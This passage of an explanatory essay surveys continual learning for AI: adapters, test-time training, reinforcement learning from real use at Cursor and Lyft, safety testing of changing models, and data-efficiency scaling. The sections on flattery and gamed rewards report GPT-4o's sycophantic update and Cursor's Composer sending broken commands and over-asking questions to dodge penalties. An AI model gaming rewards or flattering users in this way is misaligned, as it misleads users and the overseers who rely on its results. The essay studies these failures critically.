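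In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), researchers at UC Berkeley and elsewhere compared eight methods on a model with 8 billion parameters, and none was best in every setting. After training on three unrelated tasks one after another, only self-distillation left the model at or above its starting level on all three. But when the researchers trained the model on Wikipedia facts that had changed, self-distillation roughly halved its score on facts that had stayed the same. Reinforcement learning handled changed facts better, but it did badly at predicting share prices, where the feedback is mostly noise. Many jobs involve unrelated tasks, changing facts and noisy feedback, so an agent would need some way to tell which situation it was in.

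### Adapters made in a single pass

Developers can also keep the main weights fixed and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The most common kind, LoRA, replaces a table of weights $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, the adapter adds 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many.

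Training an adapter for every document would be slow. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a second network to produce adapters. This network takes the activations that a document creates in the main model and outputs $A$ and $B$ in less than a second. With an adapter in place of the passage, a model with 2 billion parameters reached 82.5% of the question-answering score it got with the passage in its window. For a document of 128,000 tokens, the adapter needed less than 50 MB of extra memory, compared with more than 12 GB for keeping the document in the window.

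In *Internalizer*, Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026) at a company called Interval applied the idea to DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, about twenty times as many as any model in earlier work. Given the correct preceding text, the model predicted the next token of an unseen document 84.9% of the time with its adapter and 63.4% without it. This is good evidence that the method works on large models, but weaker evidence that the model understood the documents, because O'Neill and colleagues found that a model can often state a fact it has learned without being able to use it. The Interval researchers have not yet reported results on practical tasks.

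Both systems turn documents into weights, so they are an alternative to a long context window. They could store a client's style guide, but not a skill learned through six months of practice, because there is no document to convert.

### Networks that keep learning as they read

In test-time training, a model keeps updating its weights while in use. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that can look back directly at only the latest 8,000 tokens. As the model reads, it predicts each next token, and after every 1,000 tokens it uses its errors to update some of the weights in the last quarter of its layers. Each of these layers also has a fixed block of weights to protect what the model learned in pretraining. The developers trained the starting weights to work well after such updates.

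At 128,000 tokens, the model predicted text slightly better than a standard transformer and ran 2.7 times as fast. But when the researchers hid a password in a text of that length, the model found it only 6% of the time, compared with 99% for the transformer. The model can directly view only 8,000 tokens, about 6% of the text, so it apparently succeeded only when the password was still within that view. The updates captured the general character of the text but lost the details. This weakness matters less if an agent also keeps exact details in notes. The model started each text with the same weights, so the tests don't show what would happen if the changes built up over months.

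Google's Nested Learning updates different parts of a network at different rates. The parts that update often adapt quickly but soon lose what they learned, while those that update rarely retain it for longer. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (*Nested Learning*, 2025) combined this with a component that learns to modify its own updates, in a model called Hope. They trained versions with up to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch. The largest averaged 58.0 on standard language tests, compared with 53.4 for a transformer of the same size.

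They also converted existing Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, which suggests that a company might not have to train a new model from scratch. In one test, models learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang from material they read. With ordinary in-context learning, performance fell sharply when models had to learn both languages in turn. A version with three extra levels of memory, each updated at a different speed, did almost as well as ordinary in-context learning did on each language alone.

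Hope has trouble with exact details too. When it had to pick one of several hidden items out of 16,000 tokens, it succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 61% for a transformer. A variant that kept the transformer's full attention matched the transformer. *VisionHOPE* (2026) found that the self-modifying component was unstable in image models unless its step size was limited. Apart from the Internalizer, all the experiments described here used models with at most 14 billion parameters. If Lampinen is right about size, the same methods should cause less forgetting in the far larger models that companies sell.

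### Why companies share one set of weights

In January 2026, Shenfeld and colleagues wrote that deployed AI systems still did not update their weights from experience. Patel complained in late November that models still lack basic learning abilities, which suggests that the leading models still did not update their weights for individual users. Companies don't disclose everything about how they run their models, so there may be an exception. Cursor's frequent updates aren't an exception, because they change a single model for all its users.

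Cost is one reason. Chips must read the weights from memory to produce each token, and one read can serve a batch of customers only if they share the same weights. At one byte per weight, a model with 284 billion parameters takes 284 GB, which needs four H100 chips. Keeping a separate copy ready for each of 10,000 customers would take 40,000 chips, many of them idle most of the time. If each customer instead had an adapter 0.4% of the model's size, all 10,000 adapters would take about as much memory as 40 full copies.

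Changing the weights also makes the keys and values that a provider stores for reused text out of date, because they depend on the weights that produced them. After an update, the model generally has to process the text again at full price. Lampinen says that the expense and difficulty of frequent or individual updates often prevent developers from combining the existing methods, even where those methods are good enough. That would make this part of the gap an engineering problem that shrinks as smaller models become more capable.

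Cheaper chips would do less to solve the privacy problem. *RADE* (2026), which proposes a way to manage deployed models, notes that people can recover memorised training text from language models. If a provider trained a shared model on one law firm's files, a rival firm might be able to extract them. Separate adapters for each firm would prevent this, but would also prevent the pooling of experience that Patel expects to make continual learning so powerful. Deleting the information later would be difficult too, since O'Neill and colleagues found that their model kept traces of facts it could no longer use.

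Bad updates are hard to undo for a similar reason. Someone who finds a false note can delete it, but if the fifth of twenty weight updates taught a model something false, the fifteen later updates all started from the damaged weights. The company could go back to the version before the mistake and repeat the later training, provided it had kept the old weights and the data. Separate adapters make this easier, because the company can remove one without changing the main weights.

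Earlier safety tests may also no longer apply after an update. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of continual learning in use is "loss of certification", not computing time. Benchmark results, security reviews and outside approvals apply to one set of weights, and a company that changes the weights may have to repeat them. *RADE* therefore recommends keeping new experience in a separate memory and updating the weights only occasionally, for stable patterns, with tests for lost skills each time. On that schedule, an AI video editor would rely mostly on notes during its first months with a client, when a human editor learns the most.

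## Reinforcement learning from real-world use

Most methods for updating a model's weights have relied on documents, expert answers or test questions that somebody had to prepare. David Silver, formerly head of reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, and Rich Sutton think AI should learn mainly from the results of its own actions.

### The Era of Experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argue that human data will soon stop producing large gains in mathematics, programming and science. Developers have used most of the data that could improve a strong model, or soon will. Imitating people also can't produce new theorems or technologies.

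Their main example is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system from DeepMind. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written, then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning with a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton expect agents to learn in a similar way outside mathematics. An agent would have one stream of experience lasting months or years, instead of separate conversations. It would act through ordinary software, sensors or laboratory equipment, and plan by predicting what its actions will do.

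Choosing the reward is the hard part, because most real-world tasks have nothing like a proof checker to verify success. In ordinary training, a person often judges an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton think this limits performance, since an agent gets no credit for a good idea that the judge fails to appreciate. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure what happened afterwards. For a cake recipe, the reward could come from people who ate the cake rather than from an expert's guess based on the recipe. Exam results, error rates and profits could also serve as rewards.

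A general assistant can't pursue only one such measure, so they suggest a second network that combines several to suit the user. For someone who wants to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps. If the user complained of exhaustion, training could adjust the network to give sleep more weight. The agent would learn from measurements all day, and occasional complaints would correct its goal.

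Silver and Sutton also count adapting within the context window as learning from experience, so their proposal doesn't require changing a model's weights, and Amodei could accept much of their argument. They also say that today's technology, with the right algorithms, is a strong enough foundation.

### Oak Lab, Ineffable and NeoCognition

Sutton sounded less satisfied with current technology in July 2026, when he and Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab. He called deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of "fundamentally new ideas", according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. He clearly sees this as a research problem. The company wants to build an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, which is roughly what a human brain uses, while a single H100 chip can draw 700 watts.

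*The Oak Architecture*, from NeurIPS, outlines Sutton's design for an agent in which every part keeps learning. The agent picks out a feature of its experience, such as a door being open, and sets itself the task of achieving it. It learns a skill for the task, learns to predict the skill's results, and uses those predictions to plan. Repeating this should let it plan with increasingly abstract ideas.

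Oak Lab has so far shown something much smaller. Its first research post, which The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* describes, deals with noisy data. Standard training spreads the blame for each error over all the weights, so the network also learns from random noise. Oak Lab's method, NetworkIDBD, extends an older algorithm of Sutton's that gives each weight its own step size:

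$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha_i\,\delta\,x_i.$$

Here $\delta$ is the prediction error, $x_i$ is the input to weight $w_i$, and $\alpha_i$ is the step size. The step size grows when successive corrections push the weight in the same direction and shrinks when they keep reversing. In Oak Lab's tests, noise kept standard training from learning the real pattern, but the new method learned it without storing or replaying any data. This is a useful result about one part of learning, but it doesn't show that the whole design works.

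Silver's own company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, the company's investors Huang and Lin describe an agent with no pretraining that learns "in a world built to teach it", presumably a simulation. But Sutton and Javed told Sequoia Capital that synthetic data is "a big mistake", so Silver and Sutton, who wrote the 2025 paper together, now seem to be relying on different kinds of experience. They wrote in that paper that earlier agents trained in simulators never progressed to open-ended real problems.

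The evidence for Ineffable is mostly its founders' record. Silver and three of the new hires worked on AlphaStar, which could beat the best human players of StarCraft II in 2019, but a game has fixed rules and a clear winner. Another start-up, NeoCognition, has raised $40 million to build agents that become specialists on the job. The company argues that current agents complete tasks as intended only half the time (The Next Web, *NeoCognition raises $40M seed to build AI agents that specialise through experience*), but that figure isn't evidence that NeoCognition can close the gap.

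### One training cycle at Cursor

The best working examples have more modest aims. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer can accept the suggestion with one key or ignore it. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how Cursor trains Tab on whether programmers accept or ignore its suggestions.

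In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability $p$, its expected reward is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Training follows the policy gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weights $\theta$:

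$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big].$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, and $R(s,a)$ is the reward for suggestion $a$ on code $s$. The model makes that suggestion with probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. Training makes suggestions with higher rewards more likely. The average is over the current model's suggestions, so each update makes the old data less useful, and Cursor has to release the new version to collect more. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

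The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The model had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion, since programmers accepted about as many as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$) and had to ignore far fewer.

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, which handles larger programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the steps of its five-hour cycle:

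1. The editor records how people respond to the current version, for example whether they keep an edit or send a dissatisfied reply.
2. Software turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. An algorithm adjusts all the model's weights to favour behaviour that earned high rewards.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its own tests to look for skills that have got worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and starts collecting responses to it.

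Developers usually train coding agents in simulated environments, where the reward can come from passing a program's tests. Jackson and colleagues say that simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person using it. Federico Cassano also says, in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, that a model can sometimes tell when it is running in a fake environment. Training on real use avoids both problems.

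In a comparison test on real users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%. Dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13% and delays by 10.3%. These are small improvements for a company with this much data, though they could add up over many cycles.

### Learning from everyone or from one user

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that systems which still receive a reward after release should never stop learning. They criticise the usual practice of freezing a system and retraining it once it performs badly. A fixed system is fine for checkers, which researchers have solved completely. But most environments are too complex for a fixed system, and they keep changing, partly because of the system's own actions.

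Their largest success is at Lyft, whose software decides which driver to send to each passenger. In 2021 Lyft introduced a version that kept learning from the results of its matches. This let drivers complete millions more rides a year and raised annual revenue by over $30 million.

Lyft and Cursor pool experience from huge numbers of people, so they can detect small improvements. Suppose users normally keep 80% of an agent's edits, and a new version raises this by 2.28%, to about 81.8%. A standard test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 7,700 edits from each version. Cursor could collect these very quickly, while a single programmer who received 50 edits a day would need about ten months.

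An agent that learns live from one person must therefore rely on larger effects, such as a client rejecting every fast cut. It could learn things that pooling data from many users would average away, since another client may love fast cuts. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations but has published results only for the shared model. Those results show that known methods can make the batch cycle very short.

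### Learning live from single attempts

Live learning is also difficult with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. GRPO has a model attempt the same task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above their average. At work, an agent usually gets one attempt, so there is no average to compare it with. A score of 0.6 on a report could reflect good work on a hard task or poor work on an easy one.

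CLaaS, the system that Fallah and colleagues introduced in June 2026, learns from single attempts. It saves each attempt with its reward, trains an adapter in the background on random samples of recent attempts, and then loads the updated adapter into the running model. Software that uses the model needs only a one-line change to where it sends requests.

Fallah and colleagues tested it on a model with 8 billion parameters. The model had to follow complicated rules while another model, playing the user, tried to make it break them and adapted its attacks as the first model improved. They used 100 scenarios in five groups of 20.

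| Method | Success on later groups | Final success on all groups | Loss on earlier groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | 27.2% | – |
| Earlier attempts kept in context | 28.3% | 24.1% | 8.9 points |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 43.9% | 8.3 points |
| PPO | 37.6% | 49.0% | 5.4 points |
| Self-distillation | 61.2% | 75.2% | 4.2 points |

The reinforcement learning methods REINFORCE++ and PPO use only the numerical reward, while self-distillation can also use written feedback, which gives much more detail about what went wrong. By the end, the model had trained on all five groups, so the 61.2% on groups it had not yet trained on is the better measure of how it handles new situations. In-context learning achieved less than half of that.

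With REINFORCE++, performance improved as the system kept and reused old attempts for up to 25 updates. It became unstable at 50 because the model had changed too much since making them. The result is promising for updating weights during use, but it comes from one small model on one kind of task, where a program reliably checked every answer.

*Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks closer to office work. The agents produced spreadsheets, reports and research files, and a simulated user gave them one score and one comment on each task. Tan and colleagues found that agents that learned only from these attempts missed better approaches.

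Their solution is for the agent to practise after the task. The system saves a copy of the files from before the task. When the computer is free, the agent retries the task several times, each in a separate copy. It uses the user's feedback on the original attempt to write a marking scheme, scores the new attempts with it, and learns from the differences in score. If those attempts score 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, the average is 0.55, and training favours the last one. The system leaves the original attempt out of this comparison because the user may mark more strictly than the agent, which would make that attempt look worse than it was.

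This method improved the performance of two small models more than the tested alternatives did, both during use and on new tasks. It depends on the agent grading its own work reasonably well, which was the weakness Greenblatt pointed out in current models. It also requires a situation that a computer can reproduce, so an agent can redo a spreadsheet overnight but can't repeat a negotiation with a supplier.

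### Rewards that arrive late

An action's results may take weeks to appear and may have many causes, but Composer usually gets a response within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be less frequent but clearer, because the user will judge a finished result.

Reinforcement learning has a standard way to handle delay, which is to estimate how much reward usually follows from each situation. Suppose drivers in a city centre go on to earn $25 in the next hour on average, while drivers in a distant suburb earn $10. A $20 ride from the centre to the suburb is then worth

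$$20 + 10 - 25 = 5$$

dollars more than the driver could otherwise expect. A $12 ride that ends in the centre is worth $12 more, so it is the better choice even though the fare is lower. Lyft's system keeps updating its value estimates from the results of its matches.

This works well for Lyft because it makes hundreds of millions of matches a year. An AI video editor might get one set of viewing figures a week, and those would also depend on the guest, the title and the day's news. No method could identify from a few such figures which cut made people leave. Silver and Sutton also see a need for research on this kind of work, since they want better ways to estimate value over long, unfinished streams of experience.

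### Flattery and gamed rewards

Users may reward an answer because it pleases them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had done well in early comparison tests with users, but it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the influence of the main reward that had kept flattery in check.

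Grounded rewards, such as exam results, are one answer. A Spanish tutor that learns from them gains nothing by praising bad grammar. Cursor checks whether an edit stays in the code, which depends less on how the user felt at the time. But Silver and Sutton would adjust the choice of measures based on users' satisfaction, so an agent could still benefit from making people feel satisfied.

People also adapt to the model, as *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out. For instance, users who learn that an agent misreads short requests may start writing longer ones. The agent's success rate then rises even though the agent hasn't improved, so a comparison between two versions could credit the wrong one.

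A model can also learn to earn a high reward without doing the work. Cursor originally threw out training examples in which Composer called a tool with an invalid command. Composer learned to send broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples carried no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures.

In another case, which was harder to spot, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, since it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Asking is often right, just as Tab is often right to suggest nothing. But the reward never discouraged further questions, so the share of responses with edits would have kept falling if Cursor hadn't noticed the decline and changed the reward.

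Jackson and colleagues treat each trick as a bug report, and argue that real users expose cheating that a simulated test would reward. This is convincing for broken commands and missing edits, which show up quickly, but less so for flattery, because users who enjoy it are unlikely to complain.

### Consent

Training a model on real-world use requires records of what people did, and some of those people never agreed to take part. A company can accept a provider's terms, but its agent also reads emails from clients and suppliers. Providers can let customers keep their data out of training. Law firms and hospitals would have the most reason to opt out, so a model trained on pooled customer data might learn least about their work.

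Tan and colleagues study small models that users run on their own computers, so the experience could stay there. *Thomson* (2026) makes a similar case for institutions that want control over their own model and data. Like separate adapters, this approach gives up pooling experience, and it doesn't settle whether an employee's corrections may be used to train a system that could replace them.

Reinforcement learning in a live product also puts customers at risk, because it requires trying actions whose results are unknown. A bad suggestion from Tab distracts the user for a moment, but bad medical or financial advice from an agent could do serious harm. Customers who agree to share their data have not necessarily agreed to be part of an experiment.

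### Testing a model that keeps changing

An update can make earlier safety tests out of date. It can also weaken the model's safety training, even if the new data is harmless, as *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) notes. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) adds that malicious users could cause this by feeding bad examples to a model that is still learning. Rules that only require a company to test a model before release would miss both accidental and deliberate weakening.

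An update that improves performance can still do harm. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) says developers should check safety separately from ability at each update. *Thomson* points out that damage may appear in skills that the tests for the new task don't cover. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) says that in robots, damage may go unnoticed until something goes wrong, and that the range of possible inputs is too large to retest everything.

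Frequent updates turn even small risks into large ones. A new version every five hours comes to about 1,750 a year. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking some safety property, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such failure in a year would be

$$1 - 0.999^{1750} \approx 83\%.$$

Tests that caught 95% of these failures would reduce the chance to about 8%. If each of 10,000 customers had a separate adapter, updating each adapter even once a day would mean testing 10,000 versions daily.

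Developers could choose which tests to run after each update. *Physical AI* (2026) proposes identifying the assumptions a change affects and repeating the checks that rely on them. This is easier when engineers change one known part than when training changes millions of weights at once. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) suggests running the updated system alongside the old one, or limiting its use, before giving it full authority. This would catch common failures better than rare ones.

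*Provably Safe Model Updates* tries to calculate a region of weights within which a chosen property is certain to hold. Training is then restricted to that region. The guarantee covers only properties that someone can state mathematically, and if the region is too small, the model can barely learn. "Never exceed this error rate on these examples" is much easier to state mathematically than "do not manipulate the user".

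Silver and Sutton accept that people would have fewer chances to step in if agents acted alone for long periods. But they see a safety benefit in continued learning. Unlike a fixed system, an agent that keeps learning could adjust when the world changes, and it could notice that people are worried or upset and change its behaviour. They also think developers could often correct a badly chosen reward as its effects appeared, though they don't guarantee it. Both benefits require the agent to learn from people's objections, and Composer's broken commands show that a model may learn to avoid the penalty instead.

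## Whether scale closes the gap in sample efficiency

An AI video editor that could safely update its weights after every job would still have only one client's work to learn from. How much it learned would depend on its sample efficiency, and language models are far less sample-efficient than people.

### Words met and tokens read

A child learns to talk from at most about 100 million words. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day will have met about 220 million by the age of 20, and a keen reader might have met twice that. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens has processed about 7.5 trillion words, which is 17,000 to 34,000 times as many as the 20-year-old. For a model trained on 1 trillion tokens, the ratio is a tenth of that. These estimates are rough because people's exposure varies widely and the leading companies rarely disclose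 their training data, but no reasonable inputs bring the ratio anywhere near 1.

The ratio leaves out what people learn by seeing and acting. But blind children learn to talk, so sight can't be what makes 100 million words enough. The ratio also doesn't account for how broad a range of things the model learns. Someone reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need about 57,000 years to read 7.5 trillion words. Some of that extra text teaches the model this wider range, so the ratio overstates how much more text a model needs than a person does to learn any one skill.

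### Pretraining as a substitute for evolution

The word count also leaves out what people inherit. In Patel's February interview, Amodei agreed that there is "an actual sample efficiency difference" but thought the usual comparison compares the wrong stages of learning. A language model starts with random weights, while a newborn's brain already has regions connected to their inputs and outputs. So Amodei places pretraining between evolution and a person's own learning, and in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning. On this view, a new employee should be compared with a trained model that has a full context window.

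Patel's objection to practice environments, which he loosely attributed to Rich Sutton, also applies to the data. If a system that learned as people do wouldn't need so much data, companies may be "scaling the wrong thing".

The size of the genome strengthens this objection. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs, and each takes 2 bits to record because there are four possibilities. The genome therefore holds at most about 6 billion bits, or 750 MB. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up more than 1,300 times as much. Evolution can't have given babies anything like a set of pretrained weights. The genome could hold compact instructions for wiring the brain, directing its attention and changing its connections with experience.

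This doesn't refute Amodei, because a short instruction can replace a great deal of experience. For example, a few lines of code can make a network treat an object the same way wherever it appears in a picture, so the network needs far fewer pictures to learn from. Evolution also tested its instructions on an immense number of lives, and the size of the genome doesn't reflect how much testing that took.

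The analogy's implications depend on what people inherit. If they mainly inherit knowledge, developers can supply the equivalent with more text. If they mainly inherit a better way of learning, more text is an inefficient substitute, and researchers still have to find that method. Skills such as algebra and programming are evidence for the second view, because people learn them from a few textbooks and some practice, even though they are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. However, these skills build on older abilities, such as language and a sense of quantity.

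### What a larger model can save

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a formula for how a language model's error depends on its size and its data. Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after a model from the same project. In the notation used here, it is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}.$$

The loss $L$ measures how badly the model predicts the next token, $N$ is the number of weights, and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The constant $E$ is the loss that would remain for any model, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers find the other constants by fitting the formula to many training runs.

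A larger model reduces only the term with $N$. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so with the original constants its loss comes to

$$1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94.$$

An infinitely large model trained on the same text would eliminate only the model-size term, 0.083. It could instead match Chinchilla's loss with about 4.4 times fewer tokens, because its data term could rise to 0.246. That reduction is small compared with a thousands-fold gap.

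More data reduces the last term, but slowly. To make that term $k$ times smaller, a developer needs $k^{1/b}$ times as much data. Hoffmann's team estimated $b$ at 0.28, so a tenfold reduction takes $10^{1/0.28} \approx 3{,}700$ times as much. For Chinchilla, that would be about 5,200 trillion tokens. That much text may not exist. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that training sets would match the whole stock of public human-written text in 2026.

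The result depends heavily on the exponent, and published fits disagree. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed Hoffmann's data from a graph and got about 0.37. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues found 0.23 to 0.24 on much smaller datasets. Their exponents describe the best loss expected with unlimited computing power, so they aren't strictly comparable with the other two.

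| Fit | Exponent $b$ | Extra data to halve the data term | Extra data to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann, 2022 | 0.28 | 12 times | 3,700 times |
| Besiroglu, 2024 | 0.37 | 7 times | 540 times |
| Kim and colleagues | 0.23–0.24 | 18–20 times | 15,000–22,000 times |

With Besiroglu's constants, an infinitely large model would need about 7 times less text than Chinchilla to match it, rather than 4.4 times less. Size alone doesn't close the gap under any of the fits. But the fits all describe particular training methods, and a better method could lower $B$ or raise $b$. Loss is also an imperfect measure of skill, because a small improvement in average prediction can include a large improvement on the few tokens that require reasoning.

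### BabyLM

BabyLM is an annual competition, started in 2023, to find better ways to train language models on limited data. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the rules don't limit computing power. They do limit rereading, and in 2026 a model in the 10-million-word track may process at most 100 million words, counting repeats, according to *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026).

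The first competition drew more than 30 entries. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winners, which used a design called LTG-BERT, outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Models of this type learn by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides, not just by predicting the next word. The 2025 winner in the small track's language tasks also filled in hidden words, and it adjusted which words it hid during training. *The BabyLM Challenge*, a participant's account in The Transmitter, adds that borrowing from how people acquire language and recombining the data in new ways can each help.

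These results show that a model can learn much of a language's grammar from about as many words as a child hears, so it doesn't need trillions of tokens for that. One of the standard tests presents pairs of sentences and checks whether the model prefers the grammatical one. A model that does well on this test may still write or reason poorly, and no method can learn organic chemistry from 100 million words that hardly mention it. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) still describes the aim as closing the gap in data efficiency between people and machines.

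### Spending more computing power on the same text

AI companies have a commercial reason to work on sample efficiency. Kim's team cites estimates that each year the text on the web grows by 3%, while the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold. The team asked how well a model could do if it were trained on only 200 million tokens with no limit on computing power.

The standard approach is to train a larger model and to train it on the same text repeatedly. Both steps improved performance at first and then made it worse, because the model began to memorise its training text instead of learning patterns that apply to new text. A model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. The basic Chinchilla formula can't describe this because it assumes that each token is used only once. A later version, which Baron's team builds on, adds a penalty for repetition that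 grows with model size.

The researchers increased weight decay to as much as 30 times its usual strength. Weight decay pulls weights towards zero during training, which discourages memorising. They also trained several models from different random starting points and averaged their predictions, a technique called ensembling. Each model tends to learn somewhat different features of the text, so the averaged predictions are better than those of any single model.

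In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) found a way to get many models with less compute. They repeatedly raised and lowered the size of the training steps and saved a copy of the model each time it settled. Each new copy was trained partly on the predictions of the one before. They then used text that no copy had been trained on to set each copy's weight in the final average. Their largest run read the same 100 million tokens 960 times in total and saved 480 copies.

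| Method | Different tokens used | Data saving | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, one model | 200 million | 2.1 times | Tuned standard method |
| The same, five models | 200 million | 3.75 times | Tuned standard method |
| The same, infinitely many models of infinite size | 200 million | 5.2 times | Tuned standard method |
| The same, further training on mathematics | 4 billion | 17.5 times | Default training on 73 billion tokens |
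| Mandal and colleagues, by loss | 100 million | 12.9 times | nanochat, a simple open training method |
| The same, by scores on three tests | 100 million | 16 times | nanochat |

The two largest savings partly reflect weaker comparisons. In the mathematics experiment, the model trained on all 73 billion tokens used default settings and scored 39.2%. With 4 billion tokens, smaller batches and repeated passes over the data raised the average score from 30.6% to 35.8%, and ensembling then raised it to 40.6%. The 5.2 figure is an extrapolation to infinitely many models, which nobody can train.

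An ensemble also takes more compute to run, because every member has to process the input. Developers can avoid most of this extra compute through distillation, which trains a single model to imitate the ensemble. Kim's team distilled an ensemble of eight into a model one-eighth its size, which kept 83% of the improvement.

In October 2026, Baron's team showed that the benefit of extra computing power depends on adjusting the settings as training grows. On 100 million tokens, an earlier method stopped improving at about $10^{19}$ operations and then got worse. When the team adjusted the settings with scale and added ensembling, loss kept falling up to $10^{20}$ operations, the largest budget they tried. Final perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word, was 14% lower than with the earlier method.

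### Whether the savings would last at frontier scale

There is a simple argument that they should. Suppose two methods have the same floor $E$ and exponent $b$, but the better one has a smaller constant, $B_2$ instead of $B_1$. It then needs

$$\left(\frac{B_1}{B_2}\right)^{1/b}$$

times less data to reach the same loss, however much data there is. Kim's team found similar exponents and floors for all their methods, and so predicts that the savings will persist.

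But the prediction is based on datasets of 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, and a training set of 10 trillion tokens is more than 6,000 times larger than the largest of these. The fitted floors also ranged from 1.89 to 1.96, a difference equal to more than two-fifths of the whole data term in the Chinchilla example. If the floors really differ, the saving could grow or disappear at frontier scale.

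In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) warn that improvements in small models often shrink in larger ones. But when they added layers to a network partway through training, its compute advantage over a standard transformer grew from 1.55 times at $10^{20}$ operations to 1.8 times at $1.2 \times 10^{21}$, and they project 2.7 times at $10^{25}$. These figures don't measure savings in training text.

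A developer also needs enough spare computing power for these methods to be worthwhile. According to a rule of thumb from Baron's team, ensembling becomes worthwhile when training compute exceeds about $14{,}000 \times U^{1.9}$ operations, where $U$ is the number of different tokens available. For 10 trillion tokens, the threshold is about $7 \times 10^{28}$ operations. Training a model that uses a trillion weights for every token on that text once takes about $6 \times 10^{25}$, over a thousand times less. If training compute grew fourfold a year, it would take about five years to reach the threshold. The rule is only a loose guide at this scale because it comes from datasets of at most 400 million tokens, but it suggests that these methods will help first where text is scarce, as in specialised mathematics or a company's records.

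A frontier model now needs 17,000 to 34,000 times as many words as a person. Even if the full sixteenfold saving held at that scale, the model would still need 1,000 to 2,000 times as many. Scale and the methods tested so far can narrow the gap in pretraining, but they fall far short of closing it.

### Learning a new task after pretraining

The low sample efficiency of pretraining may matter less than it seems, because pretraining happens once and millions of users share the result. An employer cares more about how quickly the finished model learns a new task, either in its context window or through further training.

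Models sometimes learn as efficiently as people within the context window. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. MindStudio, a software company, relays the test organisers' report that Claude Opus 5 fully solved four games no model had beaten before, at or above human-level efficiency. But it completed only about 20% of one set of games and scored zero on another 20%. Scale seems to help with this kind of learning. In *AhaBench*, for example, GPT-5.4 learned more from a bare answer than a weaker model did. This is the best evidence for Amodei's view.

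Reinforcement learning has a different difficulty, which is that each attempt can provide very little information. In pretraining, a model gets a correction at every token. If it works on a task for hours and learns only whether it passed, it receives at most one bit. When its chance of success is $p$, the average is

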